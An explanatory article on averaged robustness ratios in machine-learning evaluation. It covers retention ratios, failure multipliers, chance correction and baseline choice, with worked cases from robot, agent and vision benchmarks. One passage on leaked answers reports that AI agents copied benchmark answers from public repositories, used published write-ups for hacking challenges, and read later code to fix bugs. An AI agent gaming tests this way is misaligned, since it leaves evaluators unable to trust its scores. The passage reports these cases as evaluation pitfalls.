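# Averaged robustness ratios in machine learning: how baselines and stress tests shape the score

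## What an averaged robustness ratio measures

An averaged robustness ratio summarises in one number how well a machine-learning model performs under difficult conditions, relative to a baseline. An evaluator runs the model under several changed conditions, such as noisy images, reworded instructions or failing tools. The evaluator then divides each result by a baseline result, most often the same model's result without the change, and averages the quotients. Researchers publish such ratios for image classifiers, object detectors, language models, forecasting models, robot controllers and software agents.

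Robustness is a looser idea than an averaged ratio. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define it as a model's capacity to keep its predictive performance stable when the input data change. They add that assessing it in practice requires specifying which changes matter and how much loss is tolerable. An averaged ratio depends on a choice of changes, because someone has to pick the tests, but it doesn't include the tolerable loss. A score of 0.8 could therefore be fine for a spam filter but alarming for a clinical decision aid, which has far less room for loss.

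### Stress tests and unstressed tests

Models are usually evaluated on data held back from training. These data come from the same source as the training data, so a good result is evidence of how the model will perform on similar data, but of little else. A stress test evaluates the model under a deliberately changed condition. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that models with equally good held-out results can behave very differently under stress tests, even when they differ only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training run.

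They review three kinds of stress test:

- Stratified evaluations split an existing test set into subgroups, such as people with different skin types, and compare performance across them.
- Shifted evaluations change the test data as a whole, for example by adding noise to every image, and measure average performance again.
- Contrastive evaluations modify one input at a time and check whether the model's output for that input changes when it should not.

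An averaged robustness ratio needs an average result for each changed condition, so shifted evaluations are its usual raw material.

A model's unstressed performance, also called clean or nominal performance, is its performance on the same tasks without the change. Most stress tests come in several severities, such as light and heavy blur or short and long delays. The suite is the full set of stress tests used to compute a score, together with each test's weight.

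### Why divide at all

A model's average score under stress, reported alone, mixes up how good the model was to begin with and how much it lost. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, fog, blur and noise, at five severities each. On one standard dataset, a basic detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 36.3 out of 100 on clean images and 18.2 on average under corruption. Cascade R-CNN, which adds a more elaborate final stage to the same image-processing network, scored 40.4 and 20.1. A version of Faster R-CNN with a much larger image-processing network scored 41.3 and 23.4.

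Both of the stronger detectors beat the basic one on corrupted images, but only the one with the larger network kept a larger share of its clean score. The basic detector kept 50.2%, Cascade R-CNN 49.7%, and the detector with the larger network 56.6%. Cascade R-CNN's lead on corrupted images therefore came from its higher clean score, whereas the larger network brought both a higher clean score and a smaller proportional loss. Michaelis and colleagues report the ratio to show this difference, though they rank models by their average score under corruption.

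Another reason to divide by the starting level is that it puts results measured in different units on the same proportional scale. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the prompts of language models with typos, synonyms, irrelevant sentences and awkward rephrasings, over 13 datasets. Some of those datasets use accuracy, others an overlap score for reading comprehension or a similarity score for translation. The models' starting levels also varied a great deal, so a drop of ten points means something different in each case.

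Subtraction also separates loss from starting level, and some benchmarks use it instead of a ratio. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which tests agents that call software tools, reports clean success minus success under stress. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both 10-point losses by this measure, but their ratios are 0.89 and 0.50. The difference is more useful to readers who care about the number of extra failures, and the ratio to those who care about the share of the original success rate that was lost.

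### The general formula

Nearly all of these scores are versions of one formula:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} w_k \, \frac{S_k}{B_k}$$

Here $k$ runs over the stress tests in the suite. $S_k$ is the model's performance under stress test $k$, $B_k$ is the baseline for that test, and $w_k$ is the test's weight. The weights sum to 1. With $N$ tests of equal weight, each $w_k$ is $1/N$ and the score is the plain mean of the ratios.

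Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 tasks unstressed, 60 with noisy images, and 40 with reworded instructions. The two ratios are 60/80 = 0.75 and 40/80 = 0.50, and their mean is 0.625. If the evaluator expects noisy images to be four times as common in use as reworded instructions, and so sets the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the score becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70, even though the model has not changed.

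Both ratios in this example have the same denominator, so the evaluator could also average the success rates under stress and then divide by the baseline. The mean is 50%, and 50/80 is again 0.625. This shortcut fails when the baseline differs between tests.

### Two baselines and two directions

The word "baseline" has two meanings in this literature. An own baseline is the tested model's unstressed performance, as in the example above. A reference baseline is the performance of another system, such as an older model or a trivial predictor, usually under the same stress. Suppose an older model completes 40 of the 100 tasks with noisy images and 50 with reworded instructions. The new model's ratios are then 60/40 = 1.5 and 40/50 = 0.8, with a mean of 1.15.

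The evaluator must also decide whether the ratio compares successes or failures. A retention ratio divides success under stress by unstressed success, so 1 means no change and lower values are worse. A failure multiplier divides the failure rate, or the size of the error, under stress by its unstressed value, so 1 still means no change but higher values are worse. The model in the example fails 20 tasks unstressed, 40 with noise and 60 with rewording, which gives multipliers of 2 and 3 and a mean of 2.5.

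The two choices combine freely, and the same handful of results yields four scores:

| What goes into the ratio | Own baseline | Reference baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0.625 | 1.15 |
| Failures | 2.5 | 0.93 |

In this table, a robustness of 0.93 means that the model's failure rate is, on average over the two tests, 7% below that of an older model. A reader who sees only "robustness: 0.93" would probably assume that the model loses 7% of its performance under stress. The figures that compare a model with its own baseline don't show how well it performed to begin with. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) warn in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* that an untrained model that answers at random would score a perfect 1.

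Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of baseline in *Robo3D*, which tested models that interpret laser scans of streets. Their "resilience rate" divides a model's accuracy under corruption by its own clean accuracy. Their main measure, the mean corruption error (mCE), divides the model's errors by those of a reference model, which they call the baseline.

Forecasting researchers tend to build the ratio from errors, because a forecast of air pollution or wind power has no success rate, only a distance from what happened. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) divide each model's squared error with faulty sensor readings by its squared error with clean ones. They report the worst result across eight fault types rather than an average, and list the absolute errors separately. An earlier benchmark from the same group, *Quantifying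 Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025), instead divides clean error by disturbed error. A higher score is therefore better even though the ratio is computed from errors, with 1 meaning no harm and values near 0 meaning collapse.

### One idea under many names

These scores appear under several names. The performance drop rate of Zhu and colleagues is one minus the retention ratio, so 0 means no loss. A negative value means the model did better under stress, as GPT-4 did on one of their language-inference datasets, with an average drop rate of −0.03. A 2026 survey of robot-model safety, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, uses the same name and formula for robot success rates. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues average three ratios for software agents and cap each at 1.

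A related measure tracks individual tasks. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long physical tasks, and *SWE-Shift* (2026), one for coding agents whose workspace changes while they work, both take the tasks that an agent solved unstressed and calculate the share it also solved under stress. On the same tasks, this conditional ratio can be lower than the ordinary retention ratio but never higher, because new successes under stress do not offset losses. Of the 60 tasks that the example model completes with noisy images, perhaps only 54 are among the 80 it completed before, and the other six are new successes. The ordinary ratio is then 60/80 = 0.75, and the conditional ratio is 54/80 = 0.675.

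| Name | Source | Formula | Value if nothing is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness score | Laugros and colleagues | stressed accuracy / clean accuracy | 1 |
| Relative performance under corruption | Michaelis and colleagues | mean stressed performance / clean performance | 1 |
| Resilience rate | Kong and colleagues | stressed accuracy / clean accuracy | 1 |
| Performance drop rate | Zhu and colleagues; *Vision-Language-Action Safety* | 1 − (stressed / clean performance) | 0 |
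| Relative performance | Windmann and colleagues (2025) | clean error / stressed error | 1 |
| Fault, environment and prompt robustness | Rabanser and colleagues | stressed / clean accuracy, at most 1 | 1 |
| Conditional robustness; conditional retention rate | *MAGMA-Bench*; *SWE-Shift* | tasks solved both ways / tasks solved clean | 1 |

Every row uses its own baseline, and the same name can refer to different measures. "Relative robustness" is a retention ratio in some papers, but in the primer by Ben Braiek and Khomh it is a difference, the accuracy that a robustness-improving method adds under a shifted test. Because the names vary in meaning, it is safer to go by the formula.

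### A worked case: LIBERO-MOR

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) provides real numbers for the formula, and its design is regular enough for readers to recompute the results. The benchmark tests seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands for a robot. Many of these models also take in the robot's readings of its own position. The benchmark uses 40 tasks from LIBERO, an established set of simulated household jobs for a robot arm, such as placing a can of soup in a basket or turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it.

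The suite has 22 perturbations. Ten change the camera image, for instance with noise, blur, shadow or an obstruction that covers 10, 20 or 40% of the view. Four change the instruction through paraphrase, vaguer wording, irrelevant extra clauses or typos. Three corrupt the robot's readings of its joints and gripper. Three disturb the commands on their way to the motors, for example by delaying them one, three or five steps. The remaining two alter the scene by changing the weight and friction of objects or adding objects irrelevant to the task.

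The evaluators tested each model on every combination of 40 tasks, 22 perturbations and three severities, with five random seeds per combination. That makes 13,200 stressed attempts, or episodes, per model. The unstressed test uses the same 40 tasks with five seeds each, for 200 episodes per model. Each stressed episode has only one active perturbation and is paired with an unstressed episode that has the same task and seed. The same automatic check decides success in both. Over seven models, the total is 93,800 episodes.

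In terms of the general formula, LIBERO-MOR has 66 stress tests (22 perturbations at three severities), each with a weight of 1/66, and a single own baseline per model. Chen and colleagues divide the overall stressed success rate by the unstressed one. With one shared denominator and equal numbers of episodes, the result is the same as the mean of the 66 separate ratios. These are their main results:

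| Model | Unstressed success (%) | Stressed success (%) | Difference (points) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50 | 48.64 | −43.86 | 0.5258 |
| π0.5 | 97.00 | 62.68 | −34.32 | 0.6462 |
| UniVLA | 79.00 | 39.68 | −39.32 | 0.5023 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00 | 57.38 | −37.62 | 0.6040 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00 | 49.67 | −45.33 | 0.5229 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50 | 59.50 | −36.00 | 0.6230 |
| CogACT | 94.00 | 58.33 | −35.67 | 0.6206 |

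Every model keeps less than two thirds of its unstressed success rate under stress. The unstressed rates would not have predicted which models lose most. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both complete 95% of the unstressed episodes, but their success rates under stress differ by 7.71 points. For this pair, the ratio adds no information to the stressed success rates, because both are divided by the same 95%.

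The choice between points lost and retention ratio matters more for UniVLA, which starts far below the rest. UniVLA ranks fifth of seven by points lost, ahead of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA, but last by retention ratio, and it has the lowest success rate under stress. It lost 39.32 points out of 79, just under 50%, while AVA-VLA lost 45.33 out of 95, a little under 48%. Chen and colleagues recommend printing both success rates next to the ratio, and UniVLA's row is a good argument for doing so, because readers can't tell from the ratio alone how many points each model lost.

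## Dividing by the model's own unstressed performance

The retention ratio divides by the tested model's own unstressed success rate, so the denominator differs between models. One model can therefore get a higher ratio than another for reasons that have little to do with stress. UniVLA's fall from fifth place to last in LIBERO-MOR, the benchmark of seven robot-control models, is a mild case. The distortion grows as a model's unstressed success rate approaches the level of guessing or 100%.

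### Models that guess

Laugros and colleagues warned that a random guesser gets a perfect score of 1, and the same flaw inflates the scores of working models. On a multiple-choice test, a model that can only guess under stress still gets some answers right by luck. If $c$ is the chance level and $a$ is the model's unstressed accuracy, its retention ratio is $c/a$ rather than 0.

With four answer options, $c$ is 25%. A model with 90% unstressed accuracy that drops to guessing under stress scores 25/90 = 0.28, while a model with 30% unstressed accuracy that does the same scores 25/30 = 0.83. The second score is higher than the 0.80 of a model that falls from 90% to 72%, even though that model still answers most questions correctly.

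Laugros and colleagues compare the ratios of two networks only if their clean accuracies are similar, such as 73.3% for their standard image classifier and 73.2% for one trained with a rival method. This is a sound rule when researchers control the training, but most leaderboards contain models of very different strength. Another option is to report a random guesser's score next to the models' scores, as *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) does. Its models beat the random baseline by 43.4% on average on film reviews and by 62.9% on yes/no questions.

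The ratio is also unreliable for comparing tests with different numbers of options. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divided image classifiers' accuracy under deliberate attack by their accuracy without it. Both of their tasks had ten classes, so guessing gave 10% on each. They warn that the ratio would mislead if one task had only two classes, where guessing gives 50%. A model with 90% unstressed accuracy that was reduced to guessing would score 0.11 on the ten-class task and 0.56 on the two-class task. For such cases they suggest d′, a signal detection measure of how well an observer tells categories apart, which is 0 for pure guessing.

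### Subtracting the chance level

A simpler repair is to subtract the chance level from both numbers before dividing:

$$\text{chance-corrected ratio} = \frac{S - c}{B - c}$$

$S$ is again the performance under stress and $B$ the unstressed performance. The result is 1 if the model loses nothing, 0 if it falls to guessing, and negative if it does worse than guessing. On the four-choice test, the correction can reverse the order of two models:

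| | Unstressed (%) | Stressed (%) | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Strong model | 90 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The weak model started only 5 points above guessing and lost 3 of them, while the strong model started 65 points above guessing and lost 18.

The same thing happens with real data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested language models on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed words, for instance every noun, and measured how much above-chance accuracy survived. One of their datasets, ANLI, has three rounds of questions that people wrote specifically to fool strong models. The table takes their accuracies for one model, a version of RoBERTa, and adds both ratios, with a chance level of one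 third:

| ANLI round | Unstressed (%) | Without nouns (%) | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | 46.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 49.3 | 34.7 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 33.8 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The model's accuracy in round 3 is half a point above guessing, but the raw ratio makes it look most robust in that round. The corrected ratio reverses the order of the rounds.

Using raw ratios can also reverse the ranking of two models. On round 2, the smaller of two OLMo 3 models keeps 3% of its above-chance accuracy without nouns, and the larger keeps 19%. Converting these figures back to raw ratios gives about 0.68 for the smaller model and 0.63 for the larger. By the raw ratio alone, the smaller model would seem more robust, even though it lost nearly all of its above-chance accuracy.

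### Choosing the floor

The correction is easy to apply when all questions are multiple choice and the answers are equally common, but other tests need more thought. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never put a can of soup in a basket, so in LIBERO-MOR $c$ is close to 0 and the correction changes very little. The floor for open questions can be higher than it seems. For *CHAOS*, a benchmark of questions about distorted charts, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models completely black images instead of the charts. The models still answered between 8% and 18% of the questions correctly. Some questions, such as one about the leading cause of death in the United States, needed only general knowledge, and some numerical guesses fell within the benchmark's 5% margin.

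An evaluator who wants to know how well a model uses the evidence could therefore use the model's score without any evidence as the floor. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this for yes/no questions about biomedical research, each of which came with passages from the literature. The models kept 83 to 96% of their above-chance performance when the passages contained only nouns and verbs, but they kept 64 to 89% with no passages. With the no-passage score as the floor instead of chance, four models kept only 51 to 73% of what the passages had contributed.

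The same calculation gave 23% for GPT-4o, with a 95% confidence interval from −14% to 50%. Its scores with and without the passages were only five points apart, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. This is the main drawback of subtracting a floor, and it is worst for weak models, where the correction matters most.

A model's score can also fall towards chance for reasons other than lost information. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from an easier dataset, MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the questions, up from 52%. Its corrected ratio was 0.22, but rose to 0.49 after they subtracted each answer's average score to remove the effect of a constant preference for one answer. The first ratio had missed more than half of this retention because the model favoured one answer, not because it couldn't tell the cases apart.

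### Ratios, differences and odds

Even when a model scores well above chance, there are several reasonable ways to measure its loss under stress. Besides the difference, the retention ratio and the failure multiplier, statisticians often use odds, the number of successes per failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds change is the natural logarithm of the odds under stress minus the natural logarithm of the unstressed odds.

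Suppose that a delay in a robot's commands cuts one model's success rate from 80% to 60%. If a measure stays constant from model to model, it predicts what the same delay would do to others:

| Measure | Value for 80% → 60% | Prediction for a model at 95% | Prediction for a model at 40% | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −20 points | 75% | 20% | Points lost |
| Retention ratio | 0.75 | 71% | 30% | Share of successes lost |
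| Failure multiplier | 2 | 90% | Impossible (120% failures) | Growth factor of failures |
| Log-odds change | −0.98 | 88% | 20% | Factor by which the odds shrink |

The predictions for the stronger model range from 71% to 90%, so the measures reflect quite different assumptions about what stress does. The difference also predicts negative success rates for models that start below 20%. The log-odds change never gives impossible results, and its size is the same whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. However, it is harder to interpret, and it is undefined for a model that passes every unstressed test because there are no failures to divide by.

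If two models start from the same level, all four measures rank them the same way. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as software agents, with instructions, notes or tool descriptions that were incomplete, cluttered or wrong. On one set of tasks, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 without stress, but scored 54.1 and 36.4 respectively under stress, so all four measures rank Hunyuan-3-High higher.

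The two sets of tasks in that study are harder to compare. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, which contains work from banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which involves long sequences of tool use. Xu and colleagues conclude that Toolathlon scores fell more relative to their lower baseline. Of the four measures here, only the retention ratio (0.78 for APEX-Agents and 0.74 for Toolathlon) supports this conclusion. APEX-Agents lost more points (15.3 against 6.6), its missing points grew by a larger factor (1.52 against 1.09), and its log-odds fell further (0.66 against 0.39).

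### The case for ratios

The usual argument for the ratio is that losing the same number of points matters more for a model that has a lower unstressed score. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) makes this argument for language models, and Kunhardt and colleagues make it for image classifiers under attack.

Ratios are particularly useful when a change to a model affects its ordinary performance. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared vision-language models before and after additional training in step-by-step reasoning. The training often changed their accuracy on clean images. But the ratio of their accuracy on corrupted images to their accuracy on clean ones stayed close to that of the original models, so the training had barely changed their robustness to corruption.

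A deeper argument comes from medical statistics, where researchers have to choose whether to compare the patients a drug harms or those it leaves unharmed. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) traces a solution to a 1958 paper by Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, who advised counting the unharmed when a treatment raises a risk. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, worked out when this advice is right.

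Suppose penicillin triggers a severe allergic reaction in everyone with a certain gene, and the gene is equally common in patients with a high and a low background risk of such reactions. Of the patients who would have stayed well without penicillin, the same share stays well with it in both groups. The proportion of patients unharmed with the drug, divided by the proportion unharmed without it, is therefore the same in both groups, while the corresponding ratio for harmed patients depends on the background risk. If a drug raises a risk from 2% to 4%, applying the first ratio to a patient who starts at 3% gives a risk of about 5%, and applying the second gives 6%.

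The retention ratio is the ratio of unharmed patients with tasks in place of patients and stress in place of the drug. If an obstruction hides the target object in a quarter of a robot's tasks, a strong model and a weak one should each lose about a quarter of their successes. The strong model would fall from 80% to 60% and the weak one from 40% to 30%, so both would have a retention ratio of 0.75.

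Dividing by unstressed performance is justified only if stress never turns a failure into a success and the tasks it spoils are no more likely than others to be ones the model fails anyway. The second condition seems doubtful for many suites, because a long or cluttered task can be both harder without stress and easier to disturb. A weak model that already fails the fragile tasks will then keep a larger share of its successes than a strong model. The log-odds change has no comparable justification. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that when groups have equal shares of susceptible patients, the odds ratio is the same across them only if their background risks are also equal or the drug has no effect.

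### What published results look like

Michaelis and colleagues found two patterns in one table of object detectors, so no single one of these theories fits all the measured losses. Four versions of Faster R-CNN with increasingly powerful image-processing networks each lost between 17.6 and 18.1 points under corruption. Because the loss was nearly constant, the ratio rose with clean performance, from 0.50 to 0.57. Detectors that kept the smallest network but had different later stages lost between 17.8 and 20.5 points, and all had a ratio of about 0.50. Michaelis and colleagues infer that later stages can't recover information that the image-processing network has lost.

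Image classifiers showed another pattern when researchers tested them on newly collected images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with 1.1 extra points on the new version of ImageNet and 1.7 on the new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The more accurate models therefore lost fewer points, whereas they would have lost more if the ratio had been constant. The log-odds row of the table above comes closest to this pattern, since a model that starts 15 points higher ends up 28 points higher, or about 1.8 points for each point of its original lead.

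The ratio can therefore still depend on a model's starting level. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors under noise, calls the ratio "independent of absolute performance" and compares models and datasets on that basis, but also reports that it rises roughly linearly with accuracy. Division adjusts for the starting level, but stronger models may still be more robust, and weaker ones may have less performance to lose.

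### Counting failures in LIBERO-MOR

Whether the ratio compares successes or failures matters most for models that rarely fail. A model that falls from 99% to 98% keeps 99% of its successes but doubles its failures. Someone who pays for completed tasks will hardly notice the change, but a technician who handles each failure will have twice as much work. The log-odds change is −0.70, about the same as for a fall from 50% to 33%.

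The seven models in LIBERO-MOR start between 79% and 97%, high enough for this to reverse their order. The table recomputes Chen and colleagues' results by all four measures, with each model's rank in brackets. Rank 1 is the best:

| Model | Retention ratio | Difference (points) | Failure multiplier | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.646 (1) | −34.32 (1) | 12.44 (7) | −2.96 (6=) |
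| TBD-VLA | 0.623 (2) | −36.00 (3) | 9.00 (5) | −2.67 (5) |
| CogACT | 0.621 (3) | −35.67 (2) | 6.95 (3) | −2.42 (2) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 0.604 (4) | −37.62 (4) | 8.52 (4) | −2.65 (4) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.526 (5) | −43.86 (6) | 6.85 (2) | −2.57 (3) |
| AVA-VLA | 0.523 (6) | −45.33 (7) | 10.07 (6) | −2.96 (6=) |
| UniVLA | 0.502 (7) | −39.32 (5) | 2.87 (1) | −1.74 (1) |

π0.5 is first on retention and last on the failure multiplier. Its failure rate rises from 3.00% to 37.32%, a factor of about 12.4. UniVLA goes the other way, from last to first, because its failure rate rises from 21.00% to 60.32%, a factor of about 2.9. The log-odds change also puts UniVLA first, and leaves π0.5 tied for last with AVA-VLA, a model that succeeds 13 points less often under stress.

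π0.5 is the better choice on this evidence because it fails less often than UniVLA both with and without stress. UniVLA has the lower failure multiplier because a model that already fails often has little room to multiply its failures. Even if UniVLA failed every stressed episode, its multiplier could not exceed 100/21, or 4.8, while π0.5's could reach 33. This mirrors the guessing problem, since a model that fails every episode, stressed or not, would have a perfect multiplier of 1.

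The multiplier is also fragile here. π0.5 failed in only six of 200 unstressed episodes. One more failure would have lowered its multiplier from 12.4 to 10.7, but raised its retention ratio only from 0.646 to 0.650. The multiplier is still useful to someone who has planned around the unstressed failure rate. A team that staffed a site for three failures per hundred tasks would face 37 under these conditions, an increase that is hard to infer from the retention ratio alone.

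### When the weaker model looks more robust

Choosing a better measure from these four does not always help either. In *AgentPerturb*, Kimi-K3 fell from 40.0 to 39.0 on APEX-Agents, a loss of 2.5%, and Xu and colleagues call it the most robust model on those tasks. It ranks first of the ten models on all four measures. But it also had the lowest unstressed score, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored more than twice as high under stress, at 80.6. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which lost 46.6% of its score and came last on retention, scored higher under stress than Kimi-K3, at 47.0.

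Xu and colleagues divide by the unstressed score so that weak models don't look robust merely because they have less to lose. This helps when models lose a similar number of points, but the ratio doesn't show whether a stable model performs poorly both with and without stress.

The same problem arises in medical imaging. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small image classifiers on seven datasets with only 50 examples per class. Under common corruptions such as blur and compression, ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance, the most of the four, and ZACH-ViT kept 92%. Yet ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on the corrupted images, 1.57 against 3.14 for ABMIL. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero note that ABMIL had a weaker baseline on most of the datasets. They give it more credit for its results under PGD, a strong adversarial attack,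 where it had both the highest retention and the best average rank.

### Mixing relative and absolute loss

Some researchers have tried to build the starting level back into the score. Moured and colleagues object that earlier measures treat equal losses as equivalent even when the models differ in clean performance. Their metric for *CHAOS* combines the retention ratio with the error rate under stress:

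$$\text{score at one severity} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{(S/B)^2 + 1/B}$$

$S$ is the accuracy at that severity and $B$ the clean accuracy, both as fractions of 1. The final score is the mean over the benchmark's three severities. The numerator $1 - S$ is the absolute part, the share of questions the model gets wrong under stress. The denominator contains the squared retention ratio, which softens the penalty for models that keep most of their accuracy. When two models lose the same number of percentage points, the metric is meant to give the one with the lower clean accuracy a lower score. For example, a fall from 80% to 70% gives 0.85, and one from 60% to 50% gives 0.79.

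Moured and colleagues state that the score is 1 when a model loses nothing and 0 when it fails completely. The formula does reproduce their published results, such as 81.84 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-VL on visually distorted charts, but it doesn't have those end points. A model that loses nothing gets 1 only if its clean accuracy is already 100%, and a model that fails completely gets $1 - B$:

| Clean accuracy | Score if nothing is lost | Score after complete failure |
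|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.05 |

A model with 10% clean accuracy would therefore score at least 0.90 even if every answer under stress were wrong, which is higher than the score of any model in the benchmark. A model that stays at 40% throughout scores 0.83, less than the 0.89 of a model that drops from 95% to 80%. The published ranking avoids the worst of these distortions because the tested models all had clean accuracies of about 59% or more, but the metric doesn't solve the problem of weak models.

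Mixing also makes the published scores hard to interpret. InternVL2 and GPT-4o have almost the same overall robustness on *CHAOS*, 81.11 and 81.28. If visual and textual distortions count equally, InternVL2 drops from 85.1% on clean charts to an average of 67.9% under stress, and GPT-4o drops from 72.5% to 61.4%. InternVL2 gives more correct answers under stress, while GPT-4o keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 85% against 80%. Someone choosing a model to read damaged charts would want InternVL2, and someone studying how distortion affects a model would be more interested in GPT-4o, but the combined scores are too close to help either of them choose.

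## Which unstressed test serves as the baseline

A model's unstressed performance is its score on one test, for which an evaluator chose the tasks, prompt, grading rule and software. If any of these choices raises or lowers the score, all of the model's retention ratios shift together, because they share that denominator.

The example model from the first section had 80 successes in the unstressed run. Suppose ten of them came from a grading error that didn't affect the stressed runs. Correcting the denominator to 70 raises the model's ratio with noisy images from 0.75 to 0.86, its ratio with reworded instructions from 0.50 to 0.57, and its robustness score from 0.625 to 0.71. Adding stress tests to the suite wouldn't dilute the error, because the error multiplies every ratio by the same factor.

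### Leaked answers and tuned prompts

A benchmark's questions and answers often end up online, where a model can learn them in training or look them up during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents looked up the answers. Some agents that had to research factual questions found the benchmark in a public repository and copied the answers. Others used published write-ups to solve hacking challenges, or fixed software bugs by reading a later version of the code in the project's history.

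Leaked answers raise the denominator, so one might expect them to make a model look fragile. They do so only if they stop working under stress more often than honest solutions do. Let $G$ be the number of unstressed successes that come from skill and $L$ the number that come from leaked answers, and let $r_G$ and $r_L$ be the shares of each that survive the stress. The measured ratio is then a weighted average:

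$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{G}{G+L}\, r_G + \frac{L}{G+L}\, r_L$$

A model might have 80 successes on the baseline test, 60 from skill and 20 from leaked answers. If 75% of the successes from skill survive the stress test, the ratio without the leak would be 0.75. With the leak, it is 45/80 = 0.56 if none of the leaked answers work under stress, and 65/80 = 0.81 if all of them do. Rewording a question may break a memorised answer, while adding noise to an attached image leaves the question as recognisable as before. The same leak can therefore lower one ratio in a suite and raise another.

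Evaluators can check for leaks by writing or collecting new test items of the same kind. The new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 from the previous section are such a check. If the leading models had been ahead because they were familiar with the original test images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones, but it grew. This is weak evidence about today's language models, because their training text covers much of the web. If new items replace the old ones, the evaluator has to use them in the stressed runs too, or the ratio will mix the effect of stress with the difference between the two sets of items.

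The choice of prompt can also inflate the baseline. Suppose five phrasings of an instruction give success rates of 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84%, and the evaluator uses the best one for the unstressed test and the other four for the stress test. The other four average 79%, so the ratio is 79/84 = 0.94. It is below 1 only because the evaluator chose the best phrasing as the baseline, since the other four are ordinary alternatives. Choosing the prompt on separate tasks removes the part of its advantage that is due to chance, but the chosen prompt may still suit the model better than real users' wordings do.

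The software around a model matters in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues cite one team that improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing Python packages, and an analysis of a coding benchmark in which better tools and prompts raised performance by up to 20%. Evaluators usually find and fix such problems while setting up the unstressed test. If they don't apply a fix to the stressed runs too, the resulting gap in scores will look like damage from stress.

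### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Errors in the tasks usually lower the baseline. τ-bench is a customer service test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company policy and changes records in a database. The agent passes if the final database matches an answer key. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark and found keys that contradict the policy. For example, an agent that follows the policy fails one airline task because the task requires it to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, which the policy allows only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking.

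From this audit, Rabanser and colleagues counted 24 faulty tasks among the 50 airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks separately and rejected 25: nine because the answer key broke the policy, eight because the instructions were ambiguous and eight because of database or grading errors. The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks. Language models flagged more tasks than either audit. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues had found sound by hand. The tasks that remain in a "verified" baseline therefore depend on who checked them.

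Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, then checked each one by hand. This check is important, since dropping tasks just because agents failed them raises the unstressed success rate even if the tasks are sound.

Kirgis and colleagues measured how often 13 agents would complete a task in all of five attempts. Removing the flawed half of the tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. Most of this increase comes from averaging over half as many tasks. If the agents had never passed the flawed tasks consistently, removing them would have doubled the average to 41.6%.

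Rabanser and colleagues, whose own tests use the 26 remaining tasks, also compared them with the full set. Accuracy rose for agents across the board, but robustness did not improve reliably. Princeton's leaderboards *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the figures for 13 agents. These are the averages:

| | All 50 tasks | 26 verified tasks |
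|---|---|---|
| Unstressed success | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Ratio with failing tools | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Ratio with altered data formats and tool interfaces | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Ratio with reworded instructions | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Robustness score | 0.95 | 0.94 |

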